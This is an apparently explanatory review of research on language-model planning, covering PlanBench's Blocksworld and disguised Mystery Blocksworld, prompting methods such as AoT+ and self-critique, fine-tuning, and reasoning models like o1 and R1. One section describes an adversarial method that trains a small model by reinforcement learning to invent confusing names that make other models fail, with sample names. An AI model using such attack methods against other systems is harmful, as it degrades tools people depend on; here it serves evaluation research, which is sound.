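Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. The companion study used 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions to fine-tune GPT-3, 800 for training and 200 to monitor it, with OpenAI's default settings. The model then solved 122 of 600 test problems that were not in its training set. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the effect as limited because 20% is still low, but the original GPT-3 had solved only 6 with a one-shot prompt.

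In an earlier version of the study, Valmeekam and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model solved 82 of 500 problems when any valid plan was accepted, but 110 of 500 when the plan also had to be optimal. The second task is stricter, so a difference in ability can't explain the higher score, which suggests that the setup mattered too. The training data also contained only the starting state, the goal and the finished plan, without the reasoning that led to the plan. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4.

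The table below lists the main attempts. Each arrow goes from the score without the method to the score with it, and the Mystery scores are for the deceptive version.

| Attempt | Model | Problems | Ordinary Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL instead of English, no example | GPT-4 | 600 | 210 → 106 | 1 → 3 |
| One worked example | GPT-4 | 600 | 210 → 206 | 1 → 26 |
| State-tracking added to the example | GPT-4 | 600 | 206 → 214 | 26 → 54 |
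| "Let's think step by step" | GPT-4 | 261 single towers | 3.8% → 5.0% | not tested |
| Explained method for all Blocksworld problems | GPT-4 | 261 single towers | 3.8% → 51.3% | not tested |
| Explained method for single towers | GPT-4 | 261 single towers | 3.8% → 59.3% | not tested |
| Most common of 15 answers | GPT-4 | 100 | 40 → 42 | 4 → 4 |
| Key to the disguise | GPT-4 | not stated | not applicable | under 1% → 10% |
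| Self-critique, up to 15 rounds | GPT-4 | 100 | 40 → 55 | 4 → 0 |
| 25 attempts, checked by VAL | GPT-4 | 100 | 40 → 72 | 4 → 14 |
| Error reports from VAL, up to 15 rounds | GPT-4 | 50 already failed | 0 → 41 | 0 → 5 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems | GPT-3 | 600 | 6 → 122 | not tested |

### The quality of the record

The researchers published their full prompts, sample answers and code. A Stanford archive also holds Valmeekam and colleagues' results for 11,076 items, including the runs with feedback. Each item has the complete prompt, the recorded output and the verdict on the plan. Few negative results about language models are documented this thoroughly, and these records let readers check the results and find errors such as the faulty "overcome" rule.

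The papers are weaker evidence of how hard the researchers tried, because they print only the finished prompts and not the wordings that were tested and discarded. In the companion study, the group described GPT-4 as deterministic at the setting used, but later acknowledged that OpenAI's models had never been deterministic. With only one run per prompt, a difference like 206 versus 214 therefore means little.

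The spending was also modest. All the GPT-4 runs in the companion study, including backprompting, cost $380. In September 2024, the same group spent $1,897.55 in less than a week testing OpenAI's reasoning model o1. $380 is too little for an extensive search, although money is a crude measure of effort because careful prompt-writing mostly takes time.

Nearly all of this work came from Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University. The researchers who looked for a working prompt had also built the benchmark and had argued that language models are not the kind of system that can plan. They published results that counted against their view, such as the 59.3% and the 41 of 50, but researchers who expect a method to fail have less reason to keep improving it.

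Other groups' work supports mainly the general finding. Valmeekam and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tom Silver's group and 2023 work by Bo Liu's group as largely confirming that language models are bad at finding executable plans. Bohnet and colleagues note that Jie Huang's group had also seen GPT-4 get worse when it tried to correct its own answers, in that case to maths and common-sense questions. None of these groups repeated the tests with the single-tower prompts, the key to the disguise or the backprompting of GPT-4.

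### What nobody had tried

The worked examples in these prompts all went straight to the goal. None showed GPT-4 how to backtrack, which means going back when a move leads nowhere and trying another. Backtracking is a basic part of how conventional planners search. Later researchers got much better results from models of the same generation by using examples that did show a search.

The prompts also included few examples, usually one or two, whereas Bohnet and colleagues routinely gave their models 16 and went as high as 64. Several methods helped a little in Mystery Blocksworld, but the researchers tested them separately. They do not report giving GPT-4 the key to the disguised names, a state-tracking example and feedback from VAL all at once.

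Researchers also stopped sampling early. They made at most 25 attempts at each of 100 problems, and the Mystery score was still rising, from 4% with one attempt to 9% with 15 and 14% with 25. VAL could have checked thousands of plans per problem with very little computation. A useful version would also have measured how many problems a random planner solves with the same number of attempts.

People designed all of these prompts. In automated prompt optimization, a program instead generates many variants of a prompt, scores each on practice problems, and keeps the best to modify further. Planning suits this method well because PlanBench already had a problem generator and a validator. A program could have compared thousands of prompts, whereas the published studies compared perhaps a dozen.

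The largest omission was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. VAL could have provided the reward. Only OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 this way, but Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models, so outside researchers with enough computing power could have tried it on those. A success would have been harder to interpret than a successful prompt, because a small amount of training may bring out an ability that a model already has, but a large amount can create a new one, and the two cases are not easy to tell apart.

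## Could the same generation of models have planned with better elicitation?

The same generation of models could have planned in ordinary Blocksworld with better prompting. In 2025, three groups each published a different way of prompting GPT-4o that raised its score from about 35% to between 55% and 73%, with no outside program checking its plans. The disguised problems remained much harder, and the best score from prompting alone was 38%, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

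### Why the model has to stay the same

A newer model's success can't show whether GPT-4 lacked a planning ability or only a good prompt, because the newer model may have gained the ability in training. In a same-model test, researchers rule this out by trying a new method on the model that earlier work said couldn't plan. If the method works without doing the planning for the model, it disproves the claim that no prompt would work on that model, whereas a failure shows only that this method didn't work.

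OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4, so a test in 2024 may not have used the version that failed in 2023. Researchers can avoid this problem with Meta's LLaMA models because anyone can download a fixed copy.

### Showing the model a search

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports the best-known test of whether the same model plans better when prompted differently. Its prompting method, AoT+, builds on Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), which gives a model worked examples of a search, including wrong turns and backtracking.

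AoT+ adds a list of all the blocks' positions after every few actions in its examples, so the model can read the current state from the latest list instead of working it out from every move since the start. In one example, B starts on C, and the goal is a tower with A on B on D on C. The solution begins with picking up D and trying to stack it on C, which fails because C is not clear. After the word "Backtracking...", the solution moves B to the table, lists the new state and builds the tower.

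AoT+ also replaces the human reasoning in AoT's examples with randomly assembled search paths. To build an example, the researchers start with one sequence of moves that reaches the goal and four that do not. They take some opening steps, jump at random between states from the failed sequences, and finish with the last steps of the successful sequence.

The table compares AoT+ with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

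| Model | Blocksworld, chain-of-thought | Blocksworld, AoT+ | Logistics, chain-of-thought | Logistics, AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 82% | 14% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 73% | 16% | 70% |
| Claude | 43% | 82% | 27% | 53% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 25% | 77% | 5% | 75% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6% | 52% | 7% | 71% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4% | 5% | 2% | 14% |

GPT-4 and Claude both scored higher than the 78% that people scored in Valmeekam and colleagues' study, although those people had seen only one practice problem. The prompt barely helped the smallest LLaMA model in Blocksworld, so it does not contain plans that any model could simply copy.

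Some of the gains look larger than they are because they are measured against low chain-of-thought scores. Valmeekam and colleagues had already got 63% from LLaMA 3.1 405B with no example in the prompt, so the fairer comparison for that model is between 63% and 77%. This doesn't apply to GPT-4, which had not scored above 36% with any of the basic prompts.

Sel and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 45% with the original AoT, 44% with random wandering alone, 84% with state reminders alone, and 82% with both, so the reminders account for the whole gain over AoT. In a separate Logistics test, LLaMA 3.1 70B made far fewer mistakes about the current state with AoT+ than with AoT.

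This is surprising, because the state-tracking prompt on which GPT-4 scored 36% also wrote out the state before and after every action. But that prompt had a single example, with no wrong turns and no explanation of which block to move next. The AoT+ prompt differs in all three ways, and the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of each.

### How well does the AoT+ result hold up?

The biggest concern is the prompt itself. The Blocksworld prompt that Sel and colleagues print for AoT+ has six solved examples. Their commentary reads as if a person wrote it, and they show no sign of random wandering. In five of the six, every block goes onto the table before any tower is built. The commentary in one example then continues, "we need to simply one by one stack the blocks in sequence".

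Stechly and colleagues had already explained this general method to GPT-4 in 2024, with large gains on single towers. The method never leads to a dead end. If this was the prompt behind the 82%, a person had done the hardest part of the planning. The random version would be much better evidence that GPT-4 can search, and its prompt would be worth publishing.

The Logistics prompt also supplies a strategy, which is to sort the packages by whether they must change city and then deliver them one at a time. Its first example is 28 steps long and never backtracks, so learning to backtrack is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 14% to 80%. The example misstates a truck's position after one delivery, although its plan is correct.

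The comparison with backprompting is also doubtful. Sel and colleagues list GPT-4 with feedback from a validator at 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, and conclude that AoT+ matches or beats it. Valmeekam and colleagues had measured exactly these rates on 50 problems per domain that GPT-4 had already failed. Sel and colleagues say they ran the earlier group's code, so the match may be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the figures came from the earlier study.

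If so, the AoT+ and backprompting results are not directly comparable. With GPT-4's first-attempt successes included, backprompting would solve about 88% of all Blocksworld problems and 74% of all Logistics problems. AoT+, at 82% and 80%, would then do worse than backprompting in Blocksworld but better in Logistics.

For other models, the backprompting scores are implausibly low. In Blocksworld, Claude scored 19% with a validator's help but 43% without it. A validator accepts a valid first plan, so its feedback can't turn a success into a failure. The backprompting setup must have used a worse starting prompt or misread some of the answers. Sel and colleagues suggest that the code was tuned for GPT-4.

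Another rival method, in which the model revises its own plans, had a faulty prompt as printed. Its first solved example begins by unstacking B from D when B is on the table, and its first example of feedback rejects a valid plan. GPT-4's score of 39% with that method is weak evidence of how well models can revise their plans.

None of these problems affects AoT+'s own scores, which come from checking the models' plans mechanically. An independent replication would make the scores more convincing, but none seems to have appeared.

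### Other prompts on the same models

More examples in the prompt help, but only up to a point. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to several hundred solved problems in one prompt. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from near zero with one example to 43% with 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35% with one to 48% with 40, then stopped improving.

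They also found that small details of PlanBench's prompts had lowered Gemini's scores. Gemini did better when the prompt introduced the answer with "Your plan as plain text without formatting" instead of "My plan is as follows". It solved 30% of PlanBench's three-block problems in English and 60% in PDDL, whereas GPT-4 had done better in English. Testing with a prompt that suits one model can therefore understate another model's planning ability.

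The 2025 self-critique method of Bohnet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, made a much larger difference. It gives the model up to ten rounds to check and rewrite its plan. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on PlanBench's 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems show how much the prompt mattered:

| Prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PlanBench's English prompt, one example | 18.5% |
| One example in PDDL | 40.3% |
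| 16 examples in PDDL | 49.8% |
| 16 examples, then self-critique | 85.5% |
| The same, with five votes on each critique | 89.3% |

When a real validator replaced the model's own judgement, the score was only slightly higher, at 91.5%. Extra attempts alone can't explain the gain, because the model had to decide without help when to stop. If it could not tell good plans from bad ones, it would often have stopped too early or thrown away a correct plan.

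The improvement depended heavily on how the critique prompt was worded. On problems with three to seven blocks, the score rose from 56.1% to 57.5% when the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan in a chain of thought. It rose from 55.7% to 79.5% when the prompt gave the rules and told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write the next state.

The third method, *HyperTree Planning* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the model split a task into subtasks and then split those again, following fixed rules that the researchers derived from the benchmark's description. The model chooses which branches to develop and which complete outline to keep, then fills in the details. The next table shows the three methods beside the better of each model's two basic PlanBench scores.

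| Model | Basic prompt | AoT+ | HyperTree Planning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 82% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% | 55% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 82% (listed only as "Claude") | – | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 63% | 77% | – | – |

Every new method beat the basic prompts on every model in the table. This partly makes up for the lack of a replication of AoT+, because the general finding no longer depends on one group's prompt or code. The best method differs from model to model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46% with AoT+ but 89% with self-critique, so a researcher who had tried only AoT+ would have underestimated the model.

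### The disguised problems

Neither the main results for AoT+ nor the more detailed table in the appendix includes Mystery Blocksworld. This is a serious gap, because Mystery Blocksworld was the main evidence that models rely on familiar words.

The highest score from prompting is Gemini 1.5 Pro's in the self-critique study. It solved 22.3% of the disguised problems with solved examples, 35.2% with self-critique, and 37.8% with self-critique and voting. With a real validator it solved 37.3%, no better than self-critique with voting, so the remaining failures come mainly from writing the plans rather than checking them.

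Bohnet and colleagues describe their disguised problems once as their own set modelled on PlanBench's and once as PlanBench's 600 problems. Their printed example uses PlanBench's vocabulary of feasting and craving, so the task is at least very similar. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on ordinary Blocksworld.

Gui and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all 600 disguised problems. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved none with either model, while HyperTree Planning solved 8.7% with GPT-4o and 19.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both scores are low but well above 5%, which no standard model had reached with basic prompts.

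Training has achieved more. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes PDDL-Instruct, in which models first learn from plans that explain why each action is or isn't allowed. They then practise writing out every state and action while a validator checks each step. Llama 3 reached 64% on Mystery Blocksworld and GPT-4 reached 59%. The training took only 30 hours on two 24-gigabyte graphics cards, but it gave the models direct practice in the skill that the test measures.

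The claim that no prompt would get GPT-4 to solve the disguised problems has not been refuted so far, partly because the people with the best prompts did not report trying them with GPT-4 on those problems.

### A parallel in travel planning

In the TravelPlanner benchmark, a model must plan a trip of three to seven days, choosing flights, hotels, restaurants and sights within a budget and other constraints. The tasks use everyday language with no disguised words, but the first results were just as bad, with GPT-4 Turbo solving 0.6% of them when the benchmark appeared in 2024.

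Gui and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks from 5.6% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o's from 4.4% to 20.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 10.0%. Their method uses no external evaluator to check drafts against the constraints, so none of the improvement came from a separate program rejecting bad itineraries.

Most of the gain came from breaking the task into parts. Without that step, Gemini scored 7.2%. The model could apparently handle the parts of a trip but not organise them, and the researchers' rules told it which kinds of parts to look for. Even with this help, nearly two thirds of the itineraries failed.

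### Fine-tuning on a few examples or many

Fine-tuned GPT-3 solved only 20% of Blocksworld problems. Later models learned far more from a similar amount of data. In *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) trained GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8b on random four-block problems and tested them on new ones.

| Test problems | GPT-3.5-turbo, untrained | After 100 examples | After 1,000 examples | Llama-3-8b after 1,000 examples |
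|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 8.0% | 65.0% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 blocks | 3.6% | 61.8% | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| 5 blocks | 1.2% | 36.4% | 65.8% | 46.4% |
| 6 blocks | 0.4% | 15.4% | 34.0% | 15.0% |

The trained GPT-3.5-turbo scored 90.6% on PlanBench's own Blocksworld problems, and Llama-3-8b 84.3%. GPT-3.5 had solved 6% of those problems in 2023, although OpenAI had updated the model since then.

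Li and colleagues also developed a way of choosing training problems that differ as much as possible. Llama-3-8b needed about 20,000 random examples to reach 99% on five-block problems, but only about 7,500 chosen this way. The results with 100 examples came from random problems, so they don't depend on this selection.

In a 2024 study, Bohnet and colleagues generated about 25,500 training problems with three to seven blocks and fine-tuned a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on the shortest possible plan for each. The model solved 12% of new problems of that size with 70 examples in the prompt, and 96% after fine-tuning. On problems with 8 to 20 blocks, the fine-tuned model solved 34%, or 67% when its training had used problems that large.

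### Revealing an ability or supplying it?

Sel and colleagues say their prompt activates "latent planning capabilities". Kambhampati would describe many of the same successes differently. He thinks fine-tuning a model on solved problems turns planning into approximate retrieval, because the model can rebuild answers from similar ones it has seen. He also thinks people who prompt a model towards a solution risk the Clever Hans effect.

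The reply to the Clever Hans objection is that a prompt fixed in advance contains no solutions to the test problems. Clever Hans needed a new cue for each answer, but the AoT+ prompt gives the same six examples for every problem, so the person who wrote them can't be hinting at which block to move next. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that an automatic validator avoids the Clever Hans effect, and a fixed prompt avoids it for the same reason.

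A prompt without solutions can still contain the method for finding them. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) describes the most explicit case, a prompt that includes a written strategy for all Blocksworld problems. If a person writes the strategy, the model only has to carry it out. But in the same study, a language model also wrote strategies, given the rules, one solved problem, some instructions and an example strategy for another puzzle. When a model writes and follows the strategy, much less of the planning comes from a person.

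The AoT+ prompt gave GPT-4 the table-first method, so the model did not have to discover a strategy. It still had to read the right order from the goal, produce every action and keep track of the blocks. It did that reliably enough to solve 82% of new problems, which it could not do in 2023 with the prompts available then. Readers can count AoT+ as a success if they define planning as producing valid plans, but they have good reason not to if they think planning includes working out how to approach an unfamiliar problem.

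The self-critique results are better evidence for a hidden ability, because the instructions for checking a plan describe how actions work in any planning problem and contain no advice about blocks. Bohnet and colleagues used the same approach on other planning puzzles, with a single solved example for each. It raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 5% to 91% in a puzzle about satellites and from 26% to 79% in one about robots with grippers, but only from 0% to 8% in one about planetary rovers. Each puzzle had only 21 problems, but the largest gains are far too big to be luck.

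A more serious objection to fine-tuning is that the model may retrieve solutions instead of planning, because the puzzles are so small. If the goal fixes the position of every block, there are only about 220 different four-block problems, counting those that differ only in colour as the same. A random sample of 1,000 would include nearly all of them. A model could then score above 90% on "new" four-block problems by recognising old ones in different colours.

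The other scores are harder to explain this way. After training on a hundred examples, which cover fewer than half of those 220 problems, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 62% of the four-block tests. After 1,000 four-block examples, it also solved 66% of the five-block problems, none of which could have been in the training data. It must have learned something that carries over to larger problems, even if the effect weakens quickly as blocks are added. A hundred examples is also very few for building a new ability, which favours the view that the training mostly brought out skills the model already had. That argument is much weaker for a model trained on thousands of examples.

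Renaming the actions after training would test more directly whether a model had learned to apply stated rules or only to produce typical Blocksworld answers, since only the ability to apply rules should carry over to the new names. Bohnet and colleagues listed this as one of three kinds of generalization worth studying, but tested only new problems in the familiar vocabulary. Their 96% result therefore doesn't show whether the trained model could plan with renamed actions, such as "feast object c from object a."

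## Is the disguised version a fair test of planning?

Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version, is a fair test of whether a model can plan from written rules without help from familiar words, but a poor test of whether it can plan at all. The model also has to read the strange names and keep them apart, and a mistake there ruins a plan just as a bad strategy does. A low score is therefore evidence of poor planning only if planning is what made the problems hard.

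### The case for renaming

Renaming doesn't change the rules or the solutions, so a solver that works from the rules should do as well as before. Valmeekam and colleagues write that reasoning "should be robust to name change".

Renaming can also distinguish between models that score the same on a standard benchmark. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, imagine two such planners. One keeps track of states and searches through them, while the other relies on word associations, such as "holding" usually following "pick up". Changing the words would show which is which. They compare this to testing a vision system by blurring or covering parts of a picture. Such pictures are not normal, but the results show what the system depends on.

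Arbitrary names also occur in practice. Obadinma and Zhu mention software whose functions have machine-generated names, robots that learn their own labels for actions, and office workflows that identify each step by a long code. A model that needs familiar words to plan would be unreliable in these settings.

Conventional planners pass this test easily because they ignore what names mean, but for the same reason they can fail when a problem uses different names for the same fact. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Blocksworld that stated the goal in plain words but gave the actions and their effects new names. Fast Downward solved none of these problems because it had no way to match the two sets of names. In a set of household tasks, it solved all 59 whose goals used the same names as the actions and none of the 75 whose goals used synonyms, such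 as "heated" for "hot".

EvoPlan, which combines a language model with a validator, solved at least 97% of both kinds of mismatched problems. The language model could identify the related words. Paying attention to names is therefore often useful, and good reasoning doesn't generally require ignoring them. This doesn't excuse the failures on PlanBench, where the goals, facts and actions all use the same new names, but it explains why a system trained on ordinary language would rely on names.

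### Would people pass?

In a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax objects that the deceptive words push "against the grain of the English language". For example, "pain object a" is not a normal way to state a fact in English, and "feast" is not a verb for something done to one object from another. Random strings have no misleading meanings, but eggsyntax expects people would find them nearly incomprehensible too.

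Nobody seems to have published a test of people on Mystery Blocksworld. The experiment would be cheap, since the researchers could recruit people as they did for the ordinary version and change only the words. If most people failed, the models' failure would be much weaker evidence that they lack something people have. If most people succeeded with pen and paper, it would be much harder to argue that the test is unfair.

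GPT-4's scores suggest that the words' misleading English meanings are not the main obstacle. With one worked example, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with deceptive words but only 12 with random strings, which should have been easier if those meanings were the main obstacle. However, the counts are small, and random strings add a separate difficulty because the model has to copy 16 meaningless characters exactly every time it names an action.

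eggsyntax suggests that a fairer disguise would hide the puzzle while respecting how English works. Invented words could do this. "Glip object c off object a" sounds like an action and "object a is blicky" sounds like a fact, but neither reveals that the puzzle is about blocks. This would be easy to try, since Valmeekam and colleagues supply code for applying any renaming to PlanBench's problems, but nobody seems to have published a result.

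### Refusals

Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals show how the choice of words can interfere with the test. Valmeekam and colleagues print the output they received, a notice that the response had stopped for safety reasons. The notice lists the probability of dangerous content as "medium", and of sexual content, hate speech and harassment as "negligible". The model produced no plan to check.

The researchers were right to leave Gemini's Mystery scores blank, because refusals caused by a safety filter's mistake shouldn't count as planning failures. The same model later solved up to 38% of disguised problems when Bohnet and colleagues used better prompts. Random strings would probably avoid such refusals, because they don't mention attacks or pain.

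### Hard problems and hard names

A planning problem can be difficult because of its structure or because its names make it hard to understand. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separates structural difficulty from this difficulty of interpretation. It measures structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which stays the same when the names change.

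One old method from planning research estimates a problem's structural difficulty without solving it. It calculates how soon each missing goal fact could become true if actions never made any fact false, then adds up the results. It doesn't use the meanings of the names. Debnath and colleagues found that this estimate ranked problems in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plans, with a correlation of 0.89 in Blocksworld and 0.92 in its disguised version.

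They then tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard language model from Alibaba, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems at five levels of disguise, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. They gave it the problems in PDDL without solved examples and instructed it to reason through the changes of state.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | 95% confidence interval |
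|---|---|---|
| None | 27 (67.5%) | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 (62.5%) | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 (47.5%) | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 (37.5%) | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 (40.0%) | 26.3–55.4% |

Only the names changed, so the drop is due to either the names or chance, and chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 11 problems out of 40. It could easily explain the differences between neighbouring rows, though. Qwen never refused to answer. Its additional failures were plans with illegal or malformed actions, and a malformed action may just be a miscopied name.

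Qwen also kept more than half of its successes under full disguise, whereas GPT-4 had lost nearly all of its successes. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Debnath and colleagues used only problems that a simple search could solve quickly. Half of these Blocksworld problems needed four actions or fewer, and in about one in eight the goal was already true at the start. Still, Qwen's result shows that renaming every symbol doesn't always bring a standard language model's score close to zero.

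In another experiment in the same paper, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better on disguised problems than on ordinary ones, solving 35% of one set of 40 and 30% of the other. Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain this. The two sets contained different problems, so the comparison is less reliable than the one in the table, and a gap of two problems means little. But the model's score on ordinary Blocksworld was 30% in this experiment and 67.5% in the other, a larger difference than full renaming made. On a small set, the choice of problems can affect the score more than the names used in them.

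The disguise also affected some models more than others. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model in the same family, solved 40% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones, while Google's Gemma2-9B fell only from 40% to 27.5%. Neither these models nor the two others tested solved any Logistics problems, which used ordinary words, so readable names alone are not enough.

### Names chosen to make models fail

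Some names can be harder for models than meaningless ones. Obadinma and Zhu used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it when a reasoning model failed to solve a problem with the new names, and when the new names were far in meaning from the originals. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed problem could still be solved.

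They compared the trained attacker's names with random English words and with names from the same small model before training, when they had only asked it to be deceptive. They tested each type of disguise on 250 problems, five for each set of names. The table gives the results for four reasoning models on Blocksworld, with no solved example in the prompt.

| Model | Original names | Random English words | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
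|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next | 91% | 28% | 48% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 21% | 41% | 12% |

Three of the four models did better with the untrained attacker's names, which were meant to mislead them, than with random English words. This again suggests that false meanings aren't the main problem. However, the names may have revealed some of the original meaning, because the attacker had the task description when it generated them.

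The trained attacker's names would be hard for anyone to read. In one example, "suddenlyfurnacesundermine" means that one block is on another, "toddlerfrostingfibonacci" means to unstack, and one of the blocks is "frostingmagneticallyslaughtered". PlanBench uses single letters for its objects, but here the blocks have long names too, and pieces such as "frosting" appear in the names of both actions and blocks.

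DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed this problem. In its reasoning it wrote, "Perhaps the objects are not what I think." Its plan then began by unstacking one block from another that it was not on. The goal was for the first block to end up on the second, so the model had treated a goal as if it were already true.

Obadinma and Zhu contrast this failure with a problem that R1 solved under another set of strange names. But translated back into blocks, the solved problem needs four actions, while the failed one needs twelve because it requires completely rearranging a tower of four blocks. The failed problem was much harder in structure as well as in wording, so the contrast doesn't show that the names caused the failure. The table is better evidence because it covers many problems.

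### Translating first

If a model fails only because it can't work out what the disguised names mean while it plans, splitting the work into two steps should help. Obadinma and Zhu asked models to guess the ordinary meaning of each name from the rules, rewrote the problem in the guessed words, and asked for a plan.

The most striking improvement came in Go To Object, a very easy task in which an agent on a small grid has to turn and walk until it is next to a particular object. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time with the trained attacker's names, 98% after translation, and 100% with the original names.

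The improvement in Blocksworld was smaller. After translation, o4-mini rose from 40% to 64%, compared with 92% under the original names, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 33% to 55%, compared with 89%. Translation therefore recovered a little under half of o4-mini's loss and about two fifths of R1's.

The remaining loss could come from bad translations. Another language model judged how many of the guessed names matched the originals. In Blocksworld, it counted 49% of o4-mini's guesses and 53% of R1's as matches. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as recovering most of the symbols, which is generous, especially since the judge had already counted about a third of the disguised names as matches. Their conclusion that the models understand the domain but fail to plan in it fits the Go To Object results well but the Blocksworld results only partly.

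A simpler kind of help worked better for R1. When the researchers told it that its plan had failed and let it try again, with three attempts in all, its score with the trained attacker's names rose from 33% to 76%. Some of this gain must come from the extra guesses, but R1 could evidently solve many of the problems it had failed at first, even with the names unchanged. The same help raised o4-mini's score only from 40% to 44%.

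### Can a model see through the disguise?

A good score on the disguised version can also be misleading. Valmeekam and colleagues have published PlanBench's deceptive vocabulary and what it means, so a later model may have learned from its training text that "feast" stands for unstacking. To guard against this, they tested o1-preview on newly generated random strings. It solved 224 of 600 problems, fewer than the 317 it solved with the deceptive words but far too many for a memorized vocabulary to explain.

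Changing the names doesn't change the structure of the puzzle, though. It still has four actions, two that take hold of an object and two that release it, and a model trained on many descriptions of Blocksworld could recognize the pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since recognized familiar puzzles despite disguised names.

Recognizing Blocksworld from its rules alone takes some abstract reasoning, so it isn't cheating. But once the model recognizes the puzzle, it can use strategies it already knows, such as putting every block on the table first. Its success then shows that it can match a new description to a familiar puzzle, but not that it could plan in an unfamiliar domain.

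Testing whether a model can plan from the rules in its prompt takes new rules as well as new names. For example, a disguised Blocksworld could let the hand hold two blocks but require it to put them down in a certain order. A model that recognized Blocksworld and relied on its usual rules instead of the prompt would then write plans that break the new rule.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do in particular conditions. If a model scores lower after the renaming, that is direct evidence about its performance, because it shows how far the model's success depended on familiar words.

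The disguised version also gives some evidence about competence. If a model's success rate falls when only the names change, it doesn't have a planning procedure that works reliably regardless of the names. That was worth establishing, because fluent plans in ordinary Blocksworld could easily suggest otherwise. But the drop can't show that the model has no planning ability. It may have a procedure that works when the names are easy to follow and fails when they aren't, as R1's recovery on later attempts suggests.

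The best way to tell these possibilities apart is to help the model read the disguised problem but leave the planning to it. If this restores the score, the model could already plan and the names were interfering, as with o4-mini in Go To Object. GPT-4's score rose only to 10% when it had a key to the disguise, which points more towards a real weakness in planning, although GPT-4 had to translate and plan in the same reply.

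The objections to the disguise don't explain GPT-4's failures on ordinary Blocksworld problems, which used words like "block" and "pick up" with their usual meanings. GPT-4 failed about 65% of these, and those failures would still need explaining even if Mystery Blocksworld were excluded as unfair.

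## What happened when reasoning models took the tests, and did that refute the original claim?

Reasoning models solved most of the problems that standard models had failed. If a reasoning model counts as a language model, this refutes the claim that no language model can plan. The result doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have planned with a better prompt. Kambhampati's group at first described reasoning models as a different kind of system, so their success didn't contradict its claim about standard models. The group has since described reasoning models as language models with extra training.

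### o1 on PlanBench

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train both to write long private reasoning before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues ran them on PlanBench within a week. The table compares their zero-shot results with GPT-4's and with those of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

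| Problem set | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 210 | 340 | 587 | 582 |
| Mystery, deceptive (600) | 1 | 115 | 317 | 256 |
| Mystery, randomized (600) | 0 | 21 | 224 | – |
| Logistics (200) | 15 | – | 188 | – |
| Logistics, randomized (200) | – | – | 104 | – |
| Longer Blocksworld (110) | – | 1 | 26 | – |

o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the deceptive ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. One solved example, which had helped GPT-4, lowered o1-preview's deceptive score from 317 to 247.

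Because o1-preview didn't always follow the requested format, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite its plans in PDDL before checking them. Earlier models had to get the format right themselves. The reformatting could account for a few extra successes, but not for hundreds.

When the problems were disguised, o1-preview still lost almost half of its successes. Kambhampati had argued that a system working from the stated rules would lose none, while GPT-4 had lost nearly all. o1-preview's results fell between the two, and Valmeekam and colleagues called it an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to the earlier "approximate retrievers".

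### Longer problems and impossible ones

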